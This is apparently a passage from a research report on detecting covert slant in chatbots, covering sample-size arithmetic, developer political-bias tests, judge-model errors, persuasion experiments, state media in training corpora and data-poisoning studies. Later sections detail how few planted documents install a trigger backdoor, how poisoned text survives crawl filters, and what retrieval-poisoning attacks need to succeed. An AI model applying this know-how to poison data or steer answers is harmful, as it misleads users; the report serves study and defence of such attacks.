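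With 170 answers in each condition, a gap of about 10.5 points or more counts as significant. A true shift of 15 points will produce a gap that large about 80% of the time. With only 20 answers in each condition, the gap would have to exceed 30 points, and the investigator would miss the 15-point shift about five times in six. The number of answers needed is inversely proportional to the square of the shift, so detecting a shift half as large, such as a rise from 50% to 57.5%, would take nearly 700 answers per condition.

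One screenshot is weak evidence of an attack. An untouched chatbot favours A in 50% of its answers, and an attacked one does in 65%. Someone who thought an attack was 50% likely should raise that to 0.65 ÷ (0.65 + 0.50), or about 57%, after seeing one answer that favours A. Screenshots that people post are even weaker evidence, because people choose the ones that make their point. A user who asks an untouched chatbot five times has a 97% chance of getting at least one answer that favours A.

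A moderation filter does no better: it would flag none of the 340 answers, since favouring A breaks no rule.

The calculation assumes that the answers are independent, like coin tosses, but repeated answers to one question aren't. Ten answers to "Which wristband is best for swimmers?" all depend on the same few pages about swimming and on the model's existing tendencies on the topic. An investigator who asks that question 170 times learns a lot about how the model answers it, but almost nothing about how it answers the other questions people ask.

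Statisticians estimate the loss with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of repeats per question and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same question. With 17 questions, ten repeats of each and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, so the 170 answers carry about as much information as 46 independent ones.

This estimate applies if the investigator uses a different set of questions in each condition. Using the same questions in both is better, because each question's own leaning then cancels out. The size of the shift still varies between questions, since the planted pages may bear on only some of them. A simple and safe analysis is therefore to take, for each question, the share of answers favouring A with the pages minus the share without them, and test whether the average difference is distinguishable from zero. Adding more questions usually helps more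 than repeating the same ones.

The investigator should also name the main measure in advance. Testing stance, omissions, sources and claims separately, each at the 5% level, gives up to about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm if the four results are independent.

### How developers measure political slant

The large developers publish tests of political bias in their own models. These tests are the most detailed examples of scoring slant at scale, though they were not built to detect attacks.

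OpenAI's evaluation of October 2025 uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions per topic that range from charged liberal through neutral to charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking grades each answer from 0 to 1 on five kinds of bias: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, expressing political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully than the other, and refusing without good reason. The worst-case scores of the older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. According to OpenAI, the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Charged liberal prompts led to more biased answers than charged conservative ones did. OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed signs of political bias.

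That last figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because it is a share of all responses, including recipes and computer code. OpenAI itself says the low rate partly reflects how rarely people ask politically slanted questions. In a billion responses, 0.01% would still be 100,000. The Decoder noted that the framework reflects OpenAI's internal definitions and that the company developed it mainly for English-language and American contexts. Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, argued that the paper, read closely, shows something different from what the talk of objectivity suggests. Two of the five kinds of bias do concern how the model treats the user's opinions rather than whether its account of a subject is fair.

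The test has two further gaps for someone investigating an attack. The score measures how much bias an answer contains but not which side it favours, so a model could switch from favouring one side to favouring the other equally strongly without changing its score. OpenAI also left web search out of the evaluation, so planted pages that reach the model through retrieval cannot affect the result.

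Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses mirrored questions that it calls paired prompts. Its *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. For example, a user asks for a persuasive essay from each side of a dispute. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two answers were equally helpful, whether they acknowledged opposing views, and whether the model had refused. On the first measure, even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

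The differences among the top four are too small to mean much, as Anthropic acknowledges. The test conditions also differed, since Claude had a system prompt asking for even-handedness, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt. The paired requests are short, have no follow-up, and mainly concern American politics. Anthropic's documentation for the newer Claude Sonnet 5 again includes a section on political bias and even-handedness.

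A test published in May 2026 by Phan and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, suggests that equal helpfulness is an easy standard to meet. They matched 50 pairs of subjects from opposite sides of American politics, such as Obama and Reagan, and asked models to both praise and criticise each one. When asked to attack two religions, for example, GPT-5.5 produced a long list of Christianity's harms but declined to attack Islam as a whole, offering a shorter criticism that blamed particular laws and movements. A judge model scored each pair of answers for symmetry of rhetoric (Sentiment Consistency) and for how helpful the answers were (Helpfulness Consistency). The researchers then ran several of the same models through Anthropic's public pairs.

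| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency | Even-handedness on Anthropic's pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% |

GPT-5.5 gets 90% on one test and 38% on another because the first measures whether the model helped both sides and the second measures whether it wrote about them in the same way. The 38% is an average of scores on a three-point scale, so it does not mean that 62% of the answers were biased.

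Despite its name, Helpfulness Consistency doesn't measure how consistently a model helps the two sides. The judge marks each answer separately and Phan and colleagues average the marks, so a model that helps one side fully and the other not at all gets the same 50% as a model that half-helps both. This may partly explain why Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro score almost the same on helpfulness but 38 points apart on even-handedness.

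A deeper objection to the rhetoric test is that the paired subjects are not truly equivalent. Reagan and Obama did different things, and a model that describes them differently may be accurate. Averaging over dozens of pairs should cancel out such differences unless the errors all run one way, but the average still depends on the choice of pairs. GPT-5.5 was also the judge, so it marked its own answers. Phan and colleagues found that judges differed in how much asymmetry they counted as bias but ranked the models in the same order, so the ranking deserves more trust than the percentages.

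Scores from different publications are even harder to compare. Anthropic scored Grok 4 at 96% for even-handedness, and Phan and colleagues scored Grok 4.3 at 53% on pairs from the same public collection. The model and the judge both differed, and the settings may have too, so the drop does not show that xAI, which makes Grok, slanted the newer model. An investigator using one of these tests should run it twice with the same judge and settings, changing only the suspected influence.

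### When the scorer is wrong

Most studies use a program to score answers because reading thousands of them would take too long. The simplest program searches each answer for particular words.

*Maatphor* (Salem, Paverd and Köpf, 2023) is an early example of how searching for set phrases can misjudge answers. The researchers hid instructions in a page about Albert Einstein, telling an assistant built on GPT-3.5 to deny that he had won the Nobel Prize, and then asked the assistant whether he had won it. Their program counted the attack as successful if the answer contained none of the phrases "yes", "was awarded", "did win" and "einstein won". An honest answer such as "He received the physics prize for 1921" contains none of these, so the program would count it as a successful attack. If the program searches for strings of letters rather than whole words, it would also treat a false answer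 that mentions Einstein's eyes as honest, because "eyes" contains "yes".

Salem and colleagues also tried scoring answers by similarity, because people can agree or disagree in many ways. They collected sample answers, some from successful attacks and some not, and turned them into lists of numbers. They then scored each new answer by how many of its five nearest neighbours were successful attacks. This handles paraphrase better but needs clean samples. When they openly told the model to deceive the user about the prize, about a quarter of the supposedly false answers still said that Einstein had won it, and they had to remove these by hand. They also warn that an answer with little content, such as one that announces a summary and never gives it, can be closer to the successful samples than to the others.

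The researchers checked the best-scoring attacks by hand. Word matching and the human count both gave 60%, while the similarity method gave 72% where the human count was 80%. But they tried each attack only five times, and three successes out of five could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The models and attacks, from 2023, are also out of date, so the experiment is now useful mainly for what it shows about scoring. It had the advantage of using a question with a correct answer, which most questions about a war or a product lack.

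Most studies now use another language model as the judge. A model can recognise a paraphrase and tell a claim from its rebuttal, but its mistakes may favour one side. Ceron and colleagues tested a pair of judge models on news articles that people had labelled as left-leaning, neutral or right-leaning. The judges recognised 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so a balanced collection would seem to lean right. The gap was smaller on a second set of documents from web data, where they recognised 89% of the right-leaning documents and 81% of the left-leaning ones.

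An error that stays constant does less damage when the investigator compares two conditions, because it affects both, but it still shrinks the measured difference. Suppose the judge gets one answer in five wrong, at random, in each direction. A true rise from 50% to 65% then appears as a rise from 50% to 59%, and the investigator needs about 480 answers per condition to detect it instead of 170. A judge whose errors differ between the two conditions is more dangerous. This can happen if planted pages make the answers longer and the judge prefers long answers. The investigator should hide from the judge which condition each answer came from, to guard against deliberate or accidental favouritism.

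A second judge helps to find mistakes. When Anthropic compared judges, GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness for 92% of pairs, while human raters in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. This shows that the models are consistent, but two models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the judges differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but had not done what the user asked. This matters for content manipulation because a polite answer that avoids the substance is one way to leave information out.

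Researchers usually check a model judge against human raters, but human raters also disagree. In the study by Ceron and colleagues, two annotators labelled documents as supporting or opposing various policies. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.89 for environmental protection but only 0.48 for restrictive financial policy. People with different political loyalties can still agree about slant. Harrison (2025) describes a study, co-written by the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall, in which both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in what popular models wrote about contentious topics. That agreement makes the finding harder to dismiss as partisan, but it concerns the models' usual answers, not the effect of an attack.

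An investigator can have a model judge all the answers and at least two people mark a random sample from each condition, without knowing which condition an answer came from. The result is fairly reliable if the human marks show the same shift as the model's; otherwise, the model's marks are not evidence of slant.

### Whether readers change their minds

Slanted answers may not change anyone's opinion, since readers may ignore them or notice the slant and discount it. To measure the effect on people, researchers have to compare groups who saw different answers. It is easy to confuse studies in which the assistant slants its help without saying so, as in a content manipulation attack, with studies in which it openly argues for a position.

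Chen and colleagues ran the experiment closest to a real attack. They built a question-answering service and divided 54 people into two groups of 27. One group used the service with its normal documents. The other used it after the researchers had altered documents so that those favouring one side came up first. Neither group knew the purpose of the experiment. The documents came from a website that sets out arguments for and against public policies, so the second group largely read real arguments selected from one side. Afterwards everyone rated three proposals from 1 (strongly against) to 7 (strongly for).

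The attack aimed to raise support for genetically modified organisms, where the average was 4.88 in the normal group and 5.55 in the other. It aimed to lower support for corporate income tax, where the averages were 3.59 and 2.70, and for medical aid in dying, where they were 4.70 and 2.66. These differences are about 0.6, 0.7 and 1.2 times the standard deviation of opinion within the groups. The average difference is 1.2 points, a fifth of the scale's range.

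Those are large effects for a short session, and there are reasons to expect smaller ones elsewhere. The researchers asked for opinions only afterwards, so the two groups may have differed from the start, which is a serious possibility with 27 people in each. The result on modified organisms is barely significant at the 5% level and would not be significant after correcting for testing three topics. The participants gave their ratings right after using the service, and nobody checked whether the change lasted a week. They had also used only one service on those topics, whereas a voter also hears from friends, newspapers and opponents.

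Larger experiments had similar results. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher and colleagues (2025) had 299 Americans discuss political topics and divide up a city's budget with help from a chatbot that leaned liberal, leaned conservative or was neutral, without telling them which. People tended to move toward the chatbot's side, including some from the opposing party. In an older study, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society, some with a writing assistant that suggested phrases favouring one answer. Those who had the assistant shifted toward its side, both in what they wrote and in a later survey of their opinions. The assistant used a model that is now several generations old, but the study shows that slanted help can influence people who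 never asked for an opinion.

Slant can also move people when nobody planted it. Phan and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Potter and others with 935 voters, in which short conversations with language models reduced stated support for Donald Trump among roughly 20% of his supporters. The experiment used ordinary models with their existing leanings, so it provides some evidence about the effect of covert slant but doesn't test whether an outsider could create it. Phan and colleagues measured only answers, so their low scores for rhetorical symmetry do not show that readers were misled.

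*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports a more recent and much larger experiment, which tested open persuasion. The participants were 2,144 Americans, recruited in December 2025 and January 2026, whose views on an economic question differed from the consensus among mainstream economists. Each had a three-round conversation with GPT-4.1, which was instructed to argue for the consensus view and remain truthful. Beforehand, some participants saw a blank screen and others read a warning that the model might be biased. The strongest warning included a picture of OpenAI's chief executive beside a politician from the opposing party. People who perceived the model as biased were harder to persuade.

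This is indirect evidence about covert attacks. It suggests that attackers benefit from concealment and that a credible warning can weaken the effect. But the warning was about the model's general politics, and the model was arguing openly, whereas a reader who asks for a wristband and gets a list of products has no argument to resist. The warning also reduced the influence of a model that was telling the truth, so telling everyone to distrust chatbots would make accurate answers less influential too.

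The experiments probably overstate what a typical campaign achieves, because researchers usually give everyone in one group slanted help. In the worked example, the planted pages change only 15 answers in 100. If each changed answer moves its reader by 1.2 points, as in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the average effect over all readers is 0.18 points on the seven-point scale. If opinions have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting that effect would take about 1,100 people in each group, compared with the 170 answers per condition needed to detect the slant itself. An investigator can therefore usually show that a campaign changed a chatbot's answers long before anyone can show that it changed public opinion.

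## Material planted in the web text that models learn from

Outsiders cannot compare a commercial model with a copy trained without the suspect pages. Researchers have instead searched public collections of training text for such pages, checked whether commercial models can recite them, and trained their own small models with and without them. Most of this work concerns state media, which governments write for human readers. A few experiments test deliberate data poisoning.

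### How repetition changes an answer

When similar sentences in a corpus (a collection of training text) continue in different ways, a model learns during pretraining to give each continuation a probability that roughly matches how often it occurs.

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 sentences about a disputed referendum, of which 300 call it legitimate and 700 call it illegal. A model that had learned only these frequencies would write "legitimate" 30% of the time. If a government plants 400 more sentences calling the vote legitimate, the share rises to 700 in 1,400, or 50%. If the corpus already had 100,000 sentences on the subject, with the same 30% share, the 400 planted sentences would raise it to about 30.3%. If it had only ten, three of them favourable, the share would rise to 98%. A subject with so little reliable material that a few planted pages can dominate it is called a data void.

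Real models respond to context as well as counts, and tuning changes which learned continuations they tend to produce. It is also harder to tell whether repetition can overwrite a fact that a model already holds than whether it can sway the model's answer to a disputed question. *Layer of Truth* (2025) studies this problem in models that developers update by further pretraining on new text. It compares the process to the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to believe statements they have encountered repeatedly.

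Planted text most affects a model's answers in the language the text is written in. A model uses one set of weights for all its languages, but it reads and writes in tokens, and Chinese and English use different tokens. Training on a Chinese article therefore mainly changes what the model writes in Chinese. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which some of a model's weights mattered mostly for particular groups of languages, and other work in which a model's factual answers agreed more between languages that shared more tokens. Many languages also have far less text than English on any given subject, so there is less to outweigh planted text.

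### Chinese state media in the training data

In a May 2026 Nature paper, Waight and colleagues traced this influence in six studies, five of them about China. They began with text they could attribute to the Chinese state, which they call state-coordinated media. It consisted of 530,694 newspaper articles that followed central government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought.

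They then looked for this text in CulturaX, an open training dataset derived from Common Crawl. The Chinese part of CulturaX has about 189 million documents. They scored each document from 0 to 1 by how many five-word sequences it shared with a state-coordinated article, and counted a score of 0.2 or more as a match. At that level of overlap, human readers generally suspected copying.

About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part. Among documents that named political leaders or institutions, the rate ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the keyword. The rate for documents about football or the weather was close to the overall rate. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who excluded those sites would still train on most of the copied text.

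In *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, a Good Authority article for general readers, the same researchers report that state-produced news is 41 times more common in such a dataset than Chinese-language Wikipedia. That ratio compares copies of state text anywhere on the web with pages on Wikipedia's own site. When they searched for copies of Wikipedia's text in the same way, the ratio fell to 12, which is a fairer figure but still a large imbalance.

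OpenAI and Anthropic trained their models on their own unpublished datasets, not on CulturaX. To check these commercial models, Waight and colleagues picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words typical of state-coordinated media. They gave each model the first half of each phrase and checked whether it wrote the second half almost word for word. Three OpenAI models and two Claude models did so for between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for phrases typical of other Chinese web text. Models memorise only a small part of their training text and are more likely to memorise passages that recur, so the companies had probably trained on this material, though the test doesn't show whether it slanted the models' answers.

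To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers needed a model that they could train themselves. They chose Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta whose original training included very little Chinese. They continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents:

- scripted news articles;
- unscripted articles from state-controlled media on similar topics and dates;
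- other web documents from CulturaX, without the state-coordinated text.

The researchers tuned every version on the same English instructions and asked it 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o then judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than that of a model without the extra pretraining. After pretraining on 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80% of answers were judged more favourable, where 50% would mean no change. The other two sets also raised this share, but by less.

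One question was whether China is an autocracy. The original model answered that it is, and it still did after training on 64,000 ordinary web documents. After training on 64,000 scripted articles instead, it answered that China is a democratic country. The 80% figure measures how often answers moved in the government's favour, not how far, so it does not mean that 80% of answers praised the government.

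The shift was strongest in Chinese. It also appeared in Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean, both of which share some tokens with simplified Chinese. English answers changed too.

This experiment makes the effect look larger than it would be in a commercial model. The researchers trained Llama on the state media last, and the most recent training text tends to affect a model's answers most. The extra phase also used documents from only a single set, whereas a commercial developer would mix the same articles in with trillions of other tokens. To save computing power, the researchers trained a small number of added weights instead of the whole model. They repeated the experiment with the newer Llama 3.1, but they say it shows only a plausible mechanism, since they don't know how closely it resembles commercial training.

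### Comparing answers in two languages

If Chinese text mainly affects answers in Chinese, a model trained on Chinese state media should describe the Chinese government more favorably in Chinese than in English. The English answers can then serve as a baseline, although English text has its own biases.

Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages. They translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare each pair in one language without knowing which answer was originally in Chinese. On 70 questions about China, the assistants chose the originally Chinese answer as the more favourable one 75.3% of the time. On 191 questions about other subjects, they chose it 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance. When a language model judged the answers to the questions about China, it chose the originally Chinese answer 68.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet,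 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The rate was higher for the larger model from each company.

The researchers also tested questions they hadn't written. They used 822 real ChatGPT prompts and 130 questions from Chinese question-and-answer sites, all mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, and the Chinese answers were again more favourable.

A gap between languages can have several causes. People who write in Chinese may think better of China for reasons unrelated to scripted news, and censorship removes criticism without adding any text that a researcher could match. The Llama experiment is evidence that scripted news contributes, because scripted news moved the model further than ordinary Chinese text did. But nobody can say how much of the gap in GPT-4o comes from each cause.

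The comparison can also miss a slant that appears in both languages. In a separate test, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, gave a more pro-China answer than GPT-4o on 99% of the prompts, in English as well as Chinese. An investigator who compared only DeepSeek's Chinese and English answers might see little wrong.

For the sixth study, the researchers looked beyond China to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its national language. Text in such a language is likely to reflect that country's media. The researchers put 4,941 prompts about these countries to two GPT and two Claude models, in English and in the national language. Where the press was less free, answers in the national language tended to favour the government more than the English answers did. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were similar, or the national-language answers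 were slightly more critical of the government.

Countries with a controlled press differ from others in many ways, so this is only a correlation. But it held when the researchers used Spanish or Chinese instead of English as the comparison language, and it did not appear when they asked about the United States or China in the same languages.

By the time the paper appeared, the companies had retired nearly all the models it studied, so the researchers repeated their analyses on current ones. They report in Good Authority that the findings hold. In a test of GPT-5.5 covering 38 countries, less open media was again associated with answers that favoured those in power.

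Unlike the old tests, the new ones leave out any question that the model declined to answer in either language, according to *Cross-National Audit*, a page on the researchers' website. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the prompts, and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5%. If DeepSeek mostly refuses the sensitive questions, its score leaves out the subjects that a government would most want it to avoid.

*Memorization Evidence*, another page on the site, reports that newer and larger models complete more of the state media phrases. But the researchers let the 2026 models write up to 256 tokens, compared with 64 for the older ones, and told them to continue the text without comment. They also counted a match anywhere in the reply. Longer replies have more chances to match, so some of the increase may come from the test itself.

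Waight and colleagues believe that this influence has so far been "indirect and unintentional". They have no evidence that governments were trying to change models' answers. The Chinese officials who scripted the articles wanted to persuade newspaper readers, and the effect on chatbots was a by-product. Under this report's definition, the result is a slant but not a content manipulation attack. It would become an attack if a government learned of the effect and covertly published more material to exploit it, and the six studies give governments a reason to try.

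### What searches of web crawls can and cannot prove

The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, has published millions of articles, and several research groups think it does so partly to influence language models. *Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026 by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), examines whether this material has reached Common Crawl.

Common Crawl held 37 articles from the network in November 2024 and about 40,000 pages in English a year later. The network's English site makes its pages easy to collect by providing a sitemap, a list of pages that crawlers can follow.

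Because developers filter Common Crawl before training on it, DFRLab also tested whether a model had learned from propaganda. It gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the openings of known articles and checked whether the model wrote the rest. The model reproduced almost word for word an article by the Russian broadcaster RT that made false claims about US biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce anything from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to the Russian operation Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages. It could not usefully test the Pravda network, because most of the network's articles were published after December 2023, when Llama's training data ends.

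These tests support narrower conclusions than DFRLab draws. Llama must have trained on the text of the RT article, perhaps from a copy on another site, but it might still reject the claim when a user asks about it. Llama's failure to reproduce Reliable Russian News does not prove that Meta filtered it out, since models reproduce little of what they train on. DFRLab also writes that the Pravda pages will "almost certainly" skew future answers about Russian foreign policy. It shows that the pages are available for training but hasn't measured any change in answers. Audits of what chatbots say about Russian claims test for such skew more directly.

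Incidental technical details can affect whether a campaign's text ends up in training data. DFRLab also looked for Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms that spread state media under other names. Many Glassbridge pages load their text with JavaScript, which Common Crawl does not run, so the archived pages DFRLab checked contained no articles. Paid press releases on the same network did not depend on JavaScript, and Llama could reproduce one about a Chinese state broadcaster's documentary.

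*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, October 2026) describes a much wider search. The researchers extracted 118 million state media articles in 114 languages from FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two large open training corpora built from Common Crawl. They labelled each outlet in the resulting dataset, WorldStateMedia, as editorially independent, like the BBC, or state-controlled, like RT.

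Controlled outlets grew from about 0.14% of all pages in the English crawls of 2013 to about 0.18% in 2025. Their share of state media pages rose from 39% to 93%, while state media as a whole fell from 0.36% of English pages to 0.19%. Much of the rise to 93% came between late 2024 and mid-2025, when pages from independent outlets fell several-fold because publishers had begun to block crawlers, while pages from controlled outlets changed far less.

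The shares are much higher in some smaller languages. State media supplied 17.8% of all Uyghur pages, 8.3% of Turkmen and 7.8% of Belarusian. Controlled outlets accounted for 58.5% of the Uyghur state media pages, or roughly a tenth of all Uyghur pages.

In Chinese the share was only 0.2%, far below the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found. Li and colleagues counted pages on the outlets' own websites, while Waight and colleagues counted copied text wherever it appeared. A search by web address can therefore miss most of the text a state has circulated.

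Li and colleagues label outlets by who controls them, not by whether their articles are true. They class Al Jazeera and, since 2025, Voice of America as controlled, and they apply the 2025 labels to every earlier year. They tested whether state media changes a model's answers to questions about disputed territories, but they gave the models the articles through retrieval and did no training. Their results show how much state media a developer would collect from the web, but not what a model would learn from it.

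### Experiments with deliberate poisoning

Measuring what planted text does requires training models with and without it. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) did this with models of up to 7 billion parameters. They trained each on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which came from text they had planted.

In the test the researchers called belief manipulation, the planted documents were conversations in which an assistant always preferred one product to another, or always got a factual comparison wrong. The researchers then tuned the models as developers normally do. Using questions held back from training, they checked whether each model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the planted answer than to one favouring the alternative. The tuned models still leaned toward the planted answers, for both products and facts. One stated that Texas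 is slightly smaller than California. The attack needed no special trigger, so the bias would affect anyone who asked about the subject.

Zhang and colleagues also tried much smaller amounts, and found that planted material making up 0.001% of the training data had an effect that survived tuning. But they tested these amounts only with an attack that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger.

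Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data, each containing ordinary text followed by a trigger phrase and gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and otherwise behaved normally.

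The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. That model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet attacking it took no more poisoned documents. Until then, researchers had usually assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which becomes harder as datasets grow.

Souly and colleagues used 250 documents to plant a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish when a person types a trigger. People often cite this result as if it showed that 250 documents can change a model's opinions, which it does not. DFRLab, for example, says that so few documents can "compromise the answers" of very large models. A backdoor of this kind is probably much easier to plant than an opinion. The trigger appears nowhere else in the training data, so nothing contradicts the planted documents,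 whereas an opinion about a war or a car maker has to compete with everything else that people have written on the subject.

Continued training on clean text can slowly weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues saw this in a related experiment, where they had trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, directly tested the effect of small amounts of planted opinion. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text mixed with short passages that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a sentence praising the favoured brand than to the same sentence with the names swapped.

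The largest model preferred the planted brand 52.5% of the time without poisoning. That rose to 63.7% when planted text made up 0.001% of the training data, and to 71.2% at 0.01%. Another tenfold increase, to 0.1%, raised it only to 71.5%.

Graf and colleagues removed most of the effect by tuning the models on clean conversations. Afterward, the poisoned versions of the largest model scored only two or three points above the unpoisoned one, a gap that may be due to chance because there were just 20 test questions for each pair of brands. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift after tuning, while the two largest kept less than 15%.

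The style of the planted text also mattered. Passages that labeled the question and the answer left a slight trace in the largest tuned model, while passages without labels, which look more like ordinary web text, left none.

It is unclear how these results fit with those of Zhang and colleagues, who found that planted beliefs did survive tuning in larger models. The two teams used different tuning data and different amounts of poison. Both measured the probabilities of prepared sentences, not the answers a model would write for a user. A model can become somewhat more likely to praise Citroën on this measure and still recommend Renault in most of its replies.

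Graf and colleagues' figures also bear on whether the number of planted tokens matters more than their share. They trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, which means the 65-million-parameter model at 0.01% poison and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% each saw roughly 270,000 planted tokens. Before tuning, the models' preferences shifted by 9.5 and 11.1 points, respectively, although the planted share was ten times smaller for the larger model. With ten times as much poison, the shifts were 18.6 and 17.6 points.

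Other pairs match less well. About 600,000 planted tokens moved the 150-million-parameter model by 16.0 points, but 520,000 moved the 1.3-billion-parameter model by only 11.2. Larger models may also learn more from each example, which would hide some of the effect of dilution. Still, the number of planted tokens seems to predict the shift before tuning better than their share of the training data does. Souly and colleagues found much the same for attacks that make a model produce gibberish.

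Planted text must also get through the developer's filters. Graf and colleagues estimated how often comments planted on other people's websites would do so. They inserted text into stored copies of web pages, rather than posting on real sites, and processed the copies with the tools behind an open training corpus. Only 3.4% of pages had comments, and about 4% of the comments inserted there survived, so the chance of a planted comment surviving on a page picked at random was about 0.13%. Commercial developers may filter more or less strictly.

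### How large a share a campaign could reach

Suppose a campaign publishes 3.6 million articles of 500 tokens each, and all enter a training corpus of 15 trillion tokens, about the size of the English part of FineWeb. The articles would amount to 1.8 billion tokens, or 0.012% of the corpus. The table compares this with the experiments and with the 40,000 Pravda pages DFRLab found, assuming the pages also average 500 tokens and enter a corpus of the same size.

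| Planted text | Tokens | Share of training data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: preferences and false facts | 100 million | 0.1% | Bias remained after tuning |
| Graf and colleagues, largest model: brand preferences | 52 million | 0.1% | +19.0 points before tuning, +2.6 after |
| The same | 5.2 million | 0.01% | +18.7 points before, +3.3 after |
| The same | 520,000 | 0.001% | +11.2 points before, +2.3 after |
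| Souly and colleagues, largest model: gibberish after a trigger | 420,000 | 0.00016% | Backdoor worked |
| Imagined campaign, all articles included | 1.8 billion | 0.012% | Untested |
| English Pravda pages in Common Crawl | 20 million | 0.00013% | Untested |

The imagined campaign's share is about an eighth of the one Zhang and colleagues used, and slightly more than the middle dose in the experiment by Graf and colleagues. On that comparison, the campaign could noticeably shift a model before tuning, but the shift might mostly disappear afterwards.

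The assumption that every article gets into the corpus is generous. If the articles survived at the same rate as the comments that Graf and colleagues inserted, 72 million tokens would remain, or about 0.0005% of the corpus. The Pravda pages make up even less, about an eighth of the lowest share at which any study in the table tested an opinion.

The same campaign looks far more powerful when measured in tokens instead of by its share of the training data. Even the 20 million tokens of Pravda pages are nearly 40 times the smallest amount that shifted the largest model's brand preferences before tuning. The token count is the better measure if it continues to matter more than the share in models hundreds of times larger, trained on trillions of tokens and tuned much more heavily. The experiments on opinions don't show whether it does, because they stop at 7 billion parameters.

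The number of subjects the poison targets also matters. Graf and colleagues aimed all the poison in each model at one pair of brands, whereas a propaganda network covers many subjects. If the 1.8 billion tokens were spread evenly over 1,000 topics, each would get 1.8 million.

A campaign's share of the whole corpus is also a poor guide to its share of the text on its chosen subject. Suppose 0.1% of the corpus, or 15 billion tokens, already concerns a certain war. If the whole campaign were about that war, it would supply about 11% of the text on it. Two hundred planted articles would supply half the text on a village election with 100,000 tokens of existing coverage. None of these experiments on opinions varied the amount of competing text, so they do not show how much easier the village election would be to distort.

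## Web pages and documents written to win the answer

If a chatbot searches the web, two hundred planted articles about a village election can change its answer on the day they appear. Without search, they can't affect the answer until the model's next round of training, which may be months away. The articles don't need hidden instructions, because the model reads them as it reads any other page. If most of what it reads favours one candidate, its answer probably will too.

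### Reaching the model and influencing it

An attacker who relies on ordinary text must get the retriever, the part of the product that chooses what the model reads, to select the planted passage, and must also get the model to follow that passage when it writes the answer. *PoisonedRAG* (2024), the study on which most later work builds, calls these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. A page that repeats a question fifty times may rank first in the search but fail the generation condition because it gives the model nothing to use in its answer. A persuasive essay may fail the retrieval condition if it never touches on what people ask.

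Research systems usually rank passages by similarity of meaning. A program called an encoder turns the question and every passage into embeddings, which are lists of several hundred numbers. Texts about the same thing get similar lists. The retriever then scores each passage:

similarity = (q · d) ÷ (|q| × |d|)

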